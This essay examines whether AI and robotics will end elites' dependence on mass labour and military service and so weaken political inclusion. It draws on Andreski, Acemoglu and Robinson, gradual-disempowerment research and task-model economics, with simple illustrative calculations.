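# Whether AI and robotics end the need for mass participation, and with it mass cooperation

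## What mass participation means and how earlier technologies relied on it

Mass participation is the contribution that large numbers of ordinary people make to a country's production, taxes, wars and administration. Over the past two centuries, governments and owners of industry came to depend on millions of people to work in factories, mines and railways, pay taxes on what they earned and bought, and serve in the army during wars. Some people argue that modern societies share votes, rights and wealth widely because rulers and owners needed so many people, and that artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics will end that need because they supply the workers and soldiers as well as the tools.

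A European government that went to war in 1914 needed railway workers to carry its troops to the frontier, miners to dig coal for the locomotives, and civilians willing to serve as soldiers. The military historian Dennis Showalter wrote for HistoryNet in 2017 that non-career soldiers were the norm in Europe by 1914. A general strike, in which workers in many trades stop at once, could have kept those soldiers in their depots. A tax revolt could have cut the money for shells and rations, though loans would have made up some of the lost revenue for a while. If enough reservists had refused to serve, the government would have had no effective army.

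The same refusals would do far less harm to a government whose mines, power stations and arms factories ran without staff and whose forces consisted of autonomous machines. No such government exists, but if one did, a general strike would not stop its arms production, and a refusal to serve would not shrink its forces. A tax revolt would cost it little as long as its revenue came from the machines and not from wages. Its people could still riot or disobey, but they would have lost most of their leverage, meaning the losses a group can impose on others by withholding its work, taxes, service or obedience.

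People can have leverage and not use it, as when the armies assembled in 1914. Showalter writes in HistoryNet that even the Habsburg army, with its dozen official languages, fought well. But a ruler who fears a strike may make concessions to people who never strike, so the absence of unrest is not evidence that people lack leverage.

### Cooperation with and without a voice

Mass cooperation is the coordinated effort of millions of strangers under common institutions, whether willing or coerced. Political inclusion is the sharing of votes, rights and public spending with most of the population. Mass cooperation does not require political inclusion, although the two developed together in western Europe and North America. Dictatorships have organised millions of people without giving them any say.

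Military service is a good example. Cuba, a one-party state, had 23.5 full-time military personnel per 1,000 people, according to Reason's *Marxists* (1985), an article in an American opinion magazine. In the United States, which abolished the draft in 1973, fewer than 5 people in 1,000 served during the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001, according to Pew Research Center (2011). Democracies are also less likely than autocracies to introduce conscription (compulsory military service), according to a finding cited in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018). *Rewarding Sacrifice* (Levy, 2012) explains how an autocracy can manage conscription. Where citizens see service as a civic duty, soldiers and their families can use the honour it brings to make claims on the state. Many autocratic regimes instead give their soldiers direct advantages and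 offer no wider social contract.

### Machines that could not run without people

Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the idea its usual form. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electricity with information technology, such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so becomes cheaper for its users, and makes further inventions easier.

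None of those marks concerns how many people the technology leaves in work. AI could meet all of them, as steam did, and the question of leverage would still be open. For leverage it matters whether machines are a substitute for labour, meaning that they can do the work without people, or a complement, meaning that they make people's work more valuable. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily machines can take the place of labour in production. In a standard textbook formula, output Y depends on machines K and labour L:

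Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and the elasticity is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above one, ρ is positive, so setting labour to zero removes the labour term and leaves Y = a^(1/ρ)K, which means the machines keep producing alone. If σ is one or less, output without labour is zero however many machines there are. Workers acting together can therefore always stop production when σ is one or less, but can only reduce it when σ is above one.

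A machine can replace one worker and increase the need for another, and the steam-powered factory did both. Power looms ruined the British handloom weavers, who had worked at home, but the mills needed people to feed, watch and mend the machines, and miners to dig the coal. Factories continued to need manual labour for a long time. The historian Harold James, in a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, recalls that car workers in the early twentieth century still bent over their tools and lifted heavy objects, while their successors look at monitors and keep track of robots. The factory also gathered its workers in one place, beside an engine on which everything depended. In the summer of 1842, strikers in Lancashire went from mill to mill and stopped the engines by knocking the plugs out of the boilers. Many of them wanted the vote for all men but did not get it, so the ability to stop work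 clearly did not amount to a share in government.

The railway took long-distance traffic from coachmen and carters and gave work to drivers, signalmen, porters and track gangs. It changed armies even more. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) explain in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that an army before the railway mostly lived off the land it crossed, so the yield of local farms limited its size. Wagons helped only a little because the horses that pulled them ate so much. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains removed this limit. France first made serious use of them in war in its Italian campaign of 1859, and the telegraph let commanders direct the much larger forces that came after. A state could now field a mass army, raised from a large share of its population, in some cases as much as a tenth. The poor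 alone could not fill such an army, so governments had to take the middle and upper classes too. Onorato and colleagues argue that this pushed governments towards universal conscription, because people accept a burden more readily when they believe everyone carries it.

Their figures cover thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In years of war, the average share of the population under arms was 1.7 per cent in the nineteenth century and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth, and the average army grew from about 480,000 to about 2.8 million, mostly because of the two world wars. Army size and the share of people serving both rose after 1859 and fell after 1970, around the time cruise missiles began to let states strike precisely from far away. Countries with more railway mobilised more of their people, and once the researchers accounted for network size, the jump after 1859 was no longer statistically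 significant, as expected if railways caused it. They do not call this definitive. A state might have built lines because it expected a mass war, so they tried to rule this out by using the networks of smaller neighbouring countries as a stand-in, and their results held. Railways may also have worked indirectly, by giving people from distant places a stronger sense of belonging to one nation.

The mass-produced rifle displaced the craftsmen who had fitted the parts of each gun by hand. Factories took over and stayed busy because armies now replaced their weapons far more often than earlier generations had. Britain went through five generations of standard infantry rifle between 1871 and 1914, by Showalter's count in HistoryNet. Each rifle still needed a person to carry and aim it, so every improvement made an additional soldier more useful. People also had to make the rifles and their ammunition,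 and in the First World War women staffed munitions factories while men fought. Showalter adds that numbers were not enough, because by 1918 survival depended on small groups who saw an opening and used it together. Men who obeyed only under threat would have been poor at that, so rulers had a reason to win their soldiers over as well as to recruit them in large numbers.

Some weapons of the same period favoured the few over the many. A British-led force used the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, to destroy a larger army at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898. Industrial technology favoured the many only where the machine was useless without many operators.

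### Andreski's military participation ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the link between arms and equality into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary on the history blog Liberty and Power, quotes his starting point, that military organisation shapes society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power", by which he meant the ability to use violence. He thought economic power derived from this ability, because whoever can compel by force can take wealth or protect it. He concluded that those who control the armed forces almost always form the top layer of society.

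His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. If 2 million people serve in a country of 40 million, the ratio is 5 per cent. Researchers still use the measure. Margulies defines it in *Drafting restraint* as the size of the military relative to society, and Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives it for each country from 1816 to 2022.

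Andreski proposed that a society tends to become more equal when a large share of its people serve in the military. If a state can win its wars only by arming much of its population, it has to train and equip the same people whom its upper class would otherwise hold down by force. Holding them down becomes dangerous, and sharing some wealth and rights becomes the safer course. Levy cites Andreski for the point that welfare and political rights helped to secure the loyalty of the masses whom nineteenth-century states had armed. By the same reasoning, a state that can win with a few specialists has less to fear from everyone else and less reason to share with them.

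Ingesson and colleagues, who tested the link between conscription and the vote statistically, distinguish two pressures within this theory. The first is a bargain, in which conscription is a tax in the form of labour and people accept the law as legitimate only if they have a vote. The second is a threat, since conscription gathers large numbers of armed men who might turn on the government. The bargain should matter most during a war, when lives are at risk, and the threat in the months afterwards, when the troops are free to come home but have not yet handed in their weapons.

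The ratio is a crude measure because it leaves out munitions workers and taxpayers, on whom a modern army depends as much as on its riflemen. It can also count people who have no claim on the state. The highest value that Onorato and colleagues record before the twentieth century is 19 per cent, for Sweden in 1632, and it is that high because the Swedish army included so many foreigners. Rulers have long hired outsiders to avoid relying on their own subjects, and the practice continues. James notes in Project Syndicate that Vladimir Putin has fought in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions, and has largely spared Moscow and St Petersburg. But a ruler who taxes his people to pay mercenaries still depends on those people for the money.

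Andreski also did not expect the levelling to last. The ratio was only one of the influences he considered, and another was how easily an armed force can suppress unarmed people. Writing in 1954, he judged that the advantage was already moving away from ordinary people, because better transport and communication, together with the growing superiority of organised forces, made "keeping down the population of the world fairly easy".

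### The threshold claim

The first claim to examine is that AI and robotics differ in kind from earlier technologies because they remove the need for mass participation, and so undermine the cooperation built on it. James argues in Project Syndicate that mass armies democratized war and, with it, politics, and that power is moving away from the people again now that technology does the fighting. The claim has a technical part, that mass participation is no longer needed, and a political part, that cooperation weakens as a result. Either part can be true even if the other is false.

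The technical claim is that machines can do without people in factories and farms, fighting and policing, office work, and building and repairing the machines themselves. Replacing most workers would not make it true. If a fleet of military drones depends on two thousand technicians, those technicians can ground it, and each may have more leverage than any rifleman had in 1914. The decline of the mass army since 1970 is a partial precedent at best. Precision weapons reduced the number of soldiers great powers needed, but these powers still needed crews, engineers and a working population to pay for them.

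The political part of the threshold claim is that cooperation, and the inclusion that came with it in many countries, depended on the need for people. The history is less tidy than James's version. He dates the democratic army to the French Revolution, but Onorato and colleagues found no significant rise in mobilisation across the great powers after 1789, and they note that Napoleon let wealthy men buy a replacement. They also observe that a state that mobilises everyone has reason to treat everyone alike, which is compatible with giving everyone very little. And the established democracies kept universal suffrage as their armies shrank. A defender of the claim can answer that the same citizens were still indispensable as workers and taxpayers. That answer is reasonable, but it means that no large industrial country has yet fully tested the political part.

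If the technical part is right and the political part is wrong, the economy and the army would need hardly anyone, but most people would keep their rights anyway, out of habit, law or conviction, or because the elites (the people who control the state, the armed forces or large productive assets) find it convenient. If only the political part is right, leverage would shrink to the people whose jobs machines cannot do, so it would matter which jobs those are.

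## The case that AI and robotics differ in kind

People who accept the threshold claim expect machines to leave rulers and owners with very few jobs that need a person. The economist Noah Smith made an early version of this argument in a 2014 Quartz article, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Around 1400, he wrote, guns made it possible for a farmer with two weeks' training to shoot a nobleman who had prepared for war all his life. Rulers then had to motivate large numbers of ordinary gunmen, which gave ordinary people more power. Even Stalin and Mao needed popular support to stay in control. Smith expects this to end once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale. The owners of robot armies could then ignore public opinion and refuse to pay taxes to support people who had lost their jobs to robots.

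Smith's history is too compressed. Few of the rulers who armed peasants with muskets gave them a vote, and Onorato and colleagues trace the mass army to the railway, more than four centuries after Smith's farmer. But Smith distinguishes two changes that are easily confused. The rich may stop needing everyone else because robots do the work. They may also stop fearing everyone else because robots do the fighting, which Smith finds more alarming.

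The historian Yuval Noah Harari focused on people no longer being needed. In 2018 he wrote that the success of democracies in the twentieth century "depended on unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". Von Knebel (2026) quotes this passage in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, and takes from Harari the idea that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation. Exploited workers can strike because the people exploiting them need their work, and they lose that leverage once their work is no longer needed.

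### The argument step by step

Later writers differ in emphasis, but their arguments fit a common outline:

1. For two centuries rulers and owners have needed most people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight.
2. This need gave people leverage, and elites shared votes, rights and wealth largely because of it.
3. AI and robots will be able to do nearly all of this work and fighting more cheaply, including the work of running and repairing the machines.
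4. Competition or self-interest will lead firms and governments to use them.
5. Most people will therefore lose most of their leverage.
6. Law, habit, conscience and greater wealth will not be enough to make elites go on sharing.
7. Political inclusion will therefore shrink, and with it the cooperation that people now give willingly.

The argument depends on four claims. Historians can test whether leverage produced inclusion, and engineers and economists can test what machines can do and whether firms will use them. Nobody can yet test whether anything else would keep elites sharing. A person could find each claim likely and still doubt the conclusion, because it requires all four to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

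The writers differ in how confident they are. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine present the loss of leverage as the default outcome, which people can change only with deliberate effort. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. He also allows that AI might create great abundance and freedom.

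### What "in kind" could mean

Carvalho writes that AI has distinctive features "both of kind and degree". The most obvious is its breadth. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and the displaced workers moved to tasks that remained. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the calculator as an example. It did the sums, but a person still had to know which sums to do and why, and AI systems can increasingly do both. Carvalho describes jobs as a ladder. Industrial machines mostly replaced heavy manual labour, which people are not especially good at, so workers climbed to jobs that required thought. If AI takes those jobs too, workers may have no higher rung to climb to.

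Automating a wider range of tasks is, by itself, a difference of degree. If a factory cannot run without the people who do the last tenth of its tasks, they can still stop it. The workers' position changes completely only when almost no tasks are left for them.

A more basic difference is that AI, unlike the steam engine or the rifle, can work without a human operator. Drago and Laine imagine a company head who bought laptops for the staff in the 2000s. The laptops made the analysts more productive but could not replace them, because nobody could describe a task to a laptop in plain English and expect it to be done. An AI system that can do this doesn't need an analyst to use it. Drago and Laine expect companies to respond by hiring fewer juniors, then laying off staff from the bottom up, until a few firms have no human employees. They call this last stage their most speculative. In 2025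 they also thought that general robotics was further away than AI that could do office work, so clerks would lose their leverage before electricians did.

AI is also cheap to copy. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can run another copy of a trained AI system for the cost of the chips and electricity. Drago and Laine point out that investors now compete for a few star researchers, but that anyone with enough computing power could run an AI star researcher. Copying could therefore weaken the leverage of small groups of experts, whom automation would otherwise leave strongest. Technicians who could ground a drone fleet, for example, have that power only while their employer cannot quickly replace them. Copying does not solve physical shortages, though, because nobody can duplicate a robot's body, a chip factory or a power station as easily as a file.

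Copying could also move the power to stop production from workers to the companies that supply AI. A few of these companies might supply much of the world's mental work, and Carvalho notes that they could then cut off a country they wished to punish, which would have the effect of a national strike.

Finally, AI and robotics could replace workers and soldiers at the same time. A government that faced a general strike could send soldiers, but they often came from the same families as the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits on governments that rely on human forces. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its police and army, and individual members of those forces can refuse an order. Industrial technology left both limits in place, and even a government with Maxim guns depended on workers to mine its coal and pay for its ammunition.

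The best case that AI and robotics differ in kind is that they could run without an operator and could replace people in both work and the use of force. Each of these would remove a dependence on people that all earlier technologies kept. The range of tasks they could do and the ease of copying them mainly affect how far and how fast the change could go.

### Why elites would grant votes at all

The argument assumes that elites share power because they have to. But it is not obvious why a frightened elite would give people votes, which let them tax the rich year after year, when it could give them money. The best-known explanation comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), two of the 2024 Nobel laureates in economics. They argue that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because they feared revolution. Von Knebel repeats a remark that Acemoglu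 and Robinson attribute to Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Money alone would not have prevented a revolt, because the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, say that the threat of revolt is greatest when people have less income to lose, as in a recession. During such a crisis the elite will promise almost anything, but if it still controls the government, it can stop paying once the crisis passes. The poor know this, so a promise of payments does not satisfy them. They are satisfied by getting the vote, because it gives the people who would receive the money control over future taxes.

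Suppose people can threaten a revolt in one year out of five. An elite that promises them 10 a year but keeps power will pay only in the dangerous year, so the promise is worth an average of 2 a year. A majority with the vote can collect 10 every year. If the danger never went away, the elite would have to keep paying, and a promise might be enough. In this theory, elites therefore grant the vote in response to a threat that comes and goes.

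Economists call this a commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of the laureates' work, uses it to explain why institutions that make a whole society poorer can last so long. The problem also affects promises made by the people, who might offer to let the rich keep their property in exchange for power. A new majority could later break that promise. A bargain over an automated economy would have the same weakness on both sides. Owners who kept political control could cut a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) in any year. Voters who had agreed to a fixed tax on the owners of the machines could raise it at the next election.

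Acemoglu and Robinson have revised their theory, correcting the first proposition of their 2000 paper. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, responds to that correction. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. Countries whose citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that even a revolt that cannot win is enough to worry a ruler if it is expensive to put down.

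Von Knebel gives more weight to foreign enemies, and so to the bargain that exchanged votes for military service and taxes. He also considers employers' growing need for educated workers, but he argues that a single factory owner had little reason to support schools, because their benefits take decades to arrive and are spread across the whole economy.

The threshold claim does not depend much on which of these needs came first, because machines could end them all. But the answer affects which machines to worry about. Automated policing would do the most damage to political inclusion if elites mainly feared revolt, but office software might do more if they mainly needed skilled workers.

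### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these losses combine. Its numbers are invented. Let c be what elites would lose by conceding, p the chance of a successful revolt if they refuse, L their loss from such a revolt, and w their loss from withheld work and service. Elites who care only about their own losses concede when

c < pL + w

Suppose an industrial society has c = 10, p = 0.10, L = 80 and w = 6. If the elite refuses, it loses 0.10 × 80 + 6 = 14 on average. This is more than the 10 it would lose by conceding, so it concedes. If machines then do most of the work and policing, so that p falls to 0.02 and w to 1, the elite loses only 0.02 × 80 + 1 = 2.6 on average by refusing, so it refuses.

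Even when many people have lost their jobs, p can fall, because it is the chance that a revolt happens multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, people with little to lose are more likely to revolt. But if the chance of a revolt doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 while its chance of success drops from 0.40 to 0.04, p falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Unrest could therefore increase even as elites had less reason to give way to it.

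In the model, the elite may concede if either work or policing is automated, but refuse if both are. Suppose it would lose 7 by conceding. If only work is automated, people can still threaten to revolt, so the elite would lose 8 + 1 = 9 by refusing, and it concedes. If only policing is automated, people can still strike, so the elite would lose 1.6 + 6 = 7.6 by refusing, and it still concedes. If both are automated, it would lose only 2.6 by refusing, so it refuses.

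Other changes could work in the people's favour. Elites with far more wealth would have more to lose, so even a 2 per cent chance of losing it might worry them. With c = 10, p = 0.02 and w = 1, they concede once L exceeds 450. The chance of a successful revolt also might not fall. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will reach non-state groups within two decades. Governments would then have reason to appease those groups, though he adds that such widespread access to weapons would endanger everyone else.

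### Whether abundance would make sharing cheap

If conceding meant a loss of only 2, the elite in the automated society would concede again, because refusing means a loss of 2.6. This is a serious objection to the claim that elites would stop sharing. Drago and Laine themselves list affluence among the reasons states came to care more about their people. Most pre-industrial societies could not have given their poor serious help without going bankrupt, and AI should make help much cheaper. Drago and Laine describe the best case as a richer, more unequal version of Norway, where everyone lives well, hardly anyone works for their income, and few people can change their position.

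The objection works better for charity than for votes. Suppose a country produces 100 and a decent living for everyone costs 20. If output grows to 2,000 and the cost stays at 20, its share of output falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Voters, however, can demand more than a decent living. If they tax 30 per cent of output, they take 30 before the growth and 600 after it. The rich might not mind, since they would still have more than they could ever spend. But if they care about their rank, or want the money for a large project such as settling Mars, they could find charity cheap and still think it too expensive to let everyone vote. Charity from people who keep all the power also has the weakness that Acemoglu and Robinson identified, which is that the givers can stop.

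Abundance might also not extend to the things people most need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as the economy produced far more in total. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind rivals that let theirs reinvest the money. An elite that feared a foreign enemy could then see even a small tax as a danger.

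The economic history of democracy gives one reason to expect that elites will lose more by conceding than they did in the past. Landowners had good cause to fear voters, who could divide an estate among the people who farmed it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Von Knebel summarises research in which the growing mobility of capital limited the taxes that elites could expect and so made democracy less threatening to them. Industrial employers also benefited from public spending, because schools supplied them with better workers.

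An automated economy could reverse much of this. Most people might live on welfare payments while a minority lived on investments, so the gap between them would be wide and hard to justify by effort or talent. People might therefore demand much more redistribution. This would be simpler than breaking up a business that depends on its managers and staff, because a government could transfer shares in a fully automated company without interrupting its work. And if machines did the work, schools and clinics would no longer raise anyone's profits, so even moderate public spending would be a pure cost to the people who paid for it.

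Capital mobility could still have the opposite effect. A data centre is hard to move, but a company can register its software wherever taxes are low. Carvalho expects AI companies to charge their foreign subsidiaries for the use of intellectual property held in tax havens, which would leave governments outside the United States with little profit to tax. Elites might tolerate voting in such countries because voters could not tax their wealth, but the vote would be worth correspondingly less.

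Abundance therefore lets elites share with little loss to themselves, but it gives them no reason to. In the model, if p and w both fall to zero, a selfish elite refuses any concession that would leave it even slightly worse off. Sharing would then depend on whether elites cared about other people, and modest concern might be enough if they had little to lose. Carvalho is pessimistic about whether they would care. Medieval lords were harsh, he writes, but they lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran their estates, and custom bound them to those people. An elite with robot servants could live apart from everyone else and lose its sense of belonging to the same society.

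### Refusal and drift

In Smith's and Carvalho's accounts, an elite realises that it no longer needs or fears the population and decides to stop sharing. Drago and Laine describe organisations that follow their incentives, but they too expect powerful people to end up in control, at least for a while. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, ordinary people can lose their rights without anyone intending it or ending up in control. In gradual disempowerment, as they call it, humans lose influence over economies, states and culture as machines replace them step by step, with no seizure of power. A bank might replace its analysts because a competitor has done so, a ministry might automate its offices to save money, and an army might buy autonomous weapons because its neighbour has them.

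Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is explicit, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit and harder to notice, and it comes from economies and states needing people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines did the work, the wages would stop, and without a great deal of redistribution companies would have less reason to make things for people. They expect people's influence over government to weaken in the same way, because taxation, the security forces and the law also depend on people, including the officials and judges who now use their own judgement when they apply a rule.

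In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably and still vote, but have less and less influence on what the economy produces and what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities. The rich could lose power too, because it may pass to AI systems that no person effectively controls. Their paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. By contrast, Drago and Laine fear a permanent ruling class made up of whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour.

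Voters might notice the change and stop it while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that did not. The claim about countries assumes very severe competition. Governments have restricted profitable practices such as child labour without losing out to rivals that allowed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a rule gives up, the greater the temptation to evade it, and that if AI became as productive as they expect, limiting its use would give up far more than banning child labour did. They do not estimate how strong this pressure would be.

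Competition between countries could also weaken democracy even if no elite wanted to end it. Von Knebel reviews evidence that democracies spread partly because they performed better than dictatorships. One study he cites found that income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, and they have handled large amounts of information better than Soviet planners did. AI could remove these advantages by giving dictatorships inventions, reliable weapons and the ability to process information centrally. Von Knebel admits that researchers disagree about whether democracies are more inventive, and that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

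Refusal and drift call for different responses. If a small elite decides whether to share, others can try to bargain with it, persuade it or constrain it while they still have leverage. Preventing drift would require companies and countries to hold back together. Taxing machines and paying the proceeds to citizens would help with poverty in both cases, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people depend more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. Drago and Laine suggest watching public accounts for signs of this shift. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a much larger share would suggest that governments were beginning to rely on machines for their income.

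Carvalho is not sure that governments would receive even this money. He imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food, build its houses and look after its children, it no longer needs to sell cars or hire anyone, and the government has no transactions left to tax.

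## The case that people will remain necessary to production

No real economy is close to that of Carvalho's family, which has robot farmers and builders and hires nobody. Even *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay otherwise gloomy about AI, concedes that every advanced economy is still more or less at full employment after two hundred years of automation. Economists who expect people to remain necessary think the causes of this record will still operate when the machines are AI systems.

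### How automation creates work

The usual starting point is the task model, which Daron Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. It treats a country's output as the result of many tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a version in which people can do every task and machines can do only those that someone has automated. Automating another task affects wages in two opposing ways. The workers who used to do it move into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages (the displacement effect). But firms can now use plentiful machines where they used to need scarce people, so they produce more, and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable (the productivity effect). Wages rise when the productivity effect is larger.

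The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives bank tellers as an example in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' work, but they also let banks afford to open many more branches. Each branch still needed tellers for what the machines could not do, so the number of tellers grew.

New kinds of work have also appeared as automation has spread. The economist Alex Imas, whom *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* quotes, notes that six out of ten jobs that people hold today did not exist in 1940. He expects AI to push people towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, hospitality and live performance. Customers there pay partly because a person does the work.

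Korinek and Suh accept that innovation creates new jobs but doubt that these jobs require new abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what result is wanted, types a first attempt, reads the answer, judges it and chooses whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. A machine that could do each of them could do the whole job as soon as the job existed, so new jobs protect workers only while machines lack some human ability.

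### Comparative advantage

Suppose machines became better than people at every task, old and new. By an argument that goes back to the English economist David Ricardo, people would still have something to sell. Two sides can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better side has limited time and does best to spend it where its lead is greatest. Take a machine and a person with these invented outputs:

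| | Contracts drafted per hour | Meals cooked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 50 | 20 |
| One person | 1 | 4 |

A town with one machine and five people wants 20 meals an hour. If the machine cooks and the people draft contracts, the town gets its meals and 5 contracts. If they swap jobs, it gets the same meals and 50 contracts. The machine cooks five times as fast as a person, but each meal it cooks takes time in which it could have drafted two and a half contracts. A person who cooks a meal gives up only a quarter of a contract, so the people have a comparative advantage in cooking. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of the idea in which people trade with ants, since even a vastly more capable partner has other uses for its time.

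The argument from comparative advantage is correct, but it shows only that some trade can benefit both sides. How much the weaker side earns depends on how scarce the machines are. Suppose a machine that cooks 20 meals an hour rents for $100 an hour. Each meal costs $5, so a restaurant would pay a person who cooks four meals an hour up to $20 an hour. If firms build so many machines that the rent falls to $5, each meal costs 25 cents and the person's hour is worth at most $1, even though the person's comparative advantage in cooking hasn't changed.

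Whether anyone could live on $1 an hour depends on prices. Machines would make many goods cheaper, and people could in principle go on cooking and drafting for one another without them. But people would still need land, energy and materials, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that machines could outbid them for these. If that raises the cost of food and a room to $3 for every hour worked, a cook earning $1 an hour would not make enough to survive, even with a job.

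Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, adds that the division of labour would not last. If machines did all the drafting and people all the cooking, the number of contracts would grow with the number of machines, while the number of meals stayed the same. If the economy needed more of both, machines would soon be cooking as well. Ricardo's theory allows for this, because when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their prices.

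### The horse comparison

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief pointed to horses as workers that had not found new employment after cars and tractors took over their work. The United States had 21 million horses and similar animals in 1900 and 3 million in 1960.

In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the Berkeley economist DeLong uses horses to test the standard argument that displaced workers will always find other jobs. According to that argument, machines cut costs, prices fall, and somebody has to make whatever consumers buy with the money they save. DeLong replies that a century ago one could have said the same of horses and concluded that they would always earn their feed. The number of horses fell because the work of one more horse was worth less than its feed and care, even though horses had not become weaker or slower. The cook who earns $1 and needs $3 is in the same position.

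People remained necessary to production because, DeLong explains, every machine from the potter's wheel to the assembly line needed a human brain to guide it. He worries about computers because they compete with people for this role.

Comparing workers to horses leaves out important differences. People are also customers, many own property, and some want to buy things that only other people can supply. Most importantly, horses could not organise against the owners who decided whether they lived. People who faced a similar loss would resist, and a government would have to take that resistance into account.

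This is a good reason to expect a different outcome, though it cannot show that people will remain necessary. People without a role in production would have to rely mainly on their votes and their ability to riot.

### Slow steps and slow adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy as earlier powerful technologies did, through decades of adjustment. They still think the change will be large, and compare AI with the industrial revolution.

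In the 2026 AI as Normal Technology talk, Narayanan divides this process into four stages. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn it into products, early users experiment, and finally whole industries reorganise, which he expects to take longest. The first factory owners to adopt electricity replaced only the central steam engine, and this did not work. Electricity could power a machine wherever it stood, but it took forty years for owners to learn to lay out the factory around an assembly line and change how they trained and hired people. Narayanan thinks the last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

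Software is his main example because programmers took up AI so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test, maintain and take responsibility for it. AI has mostly sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, increased lines of code about eightfold but software releases by only 30 per cent.

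The second figure can be so much smaller because AI doesn't speed up every step of the work. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of it. If a project took three days and AI eliminates the day spent on code, the team still needs two days, so it can finish at most 50 per cent more projects, however good AI becomes at writing code. Some steps in medicine are even slower, since a new treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and a better idea for a drug does not make the patients respond sooner.

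*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people verify machines' work limits growth in a highly automated economy. On its account, people therefore keep an advantage in setting goals, confirming results and accepting liability.

A slow step would not save many jobs if customers wanted only a fixed amount of the product. Farm machinery cut the demand for farm workers so sharply because people can eat only so much. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold, and they expect cheaper code to increase the demand for engineers. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

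Such a job would carry a lot of leverage, like that of the technicians who could ground a drone fleet, but how much depends on why the supervisor is needed. One reason is that AI makes unpredictable mistakes. Narayanan's team found that AI agents became far more accurate over about two years, but their reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and coping with small changes, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if this problem disappears, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. That would keep people in work, but supervisors required only by law would have less leverage than workers nobody can replace, because the government could respond to a strike by suspending the law and letting the machines run unsupervised.

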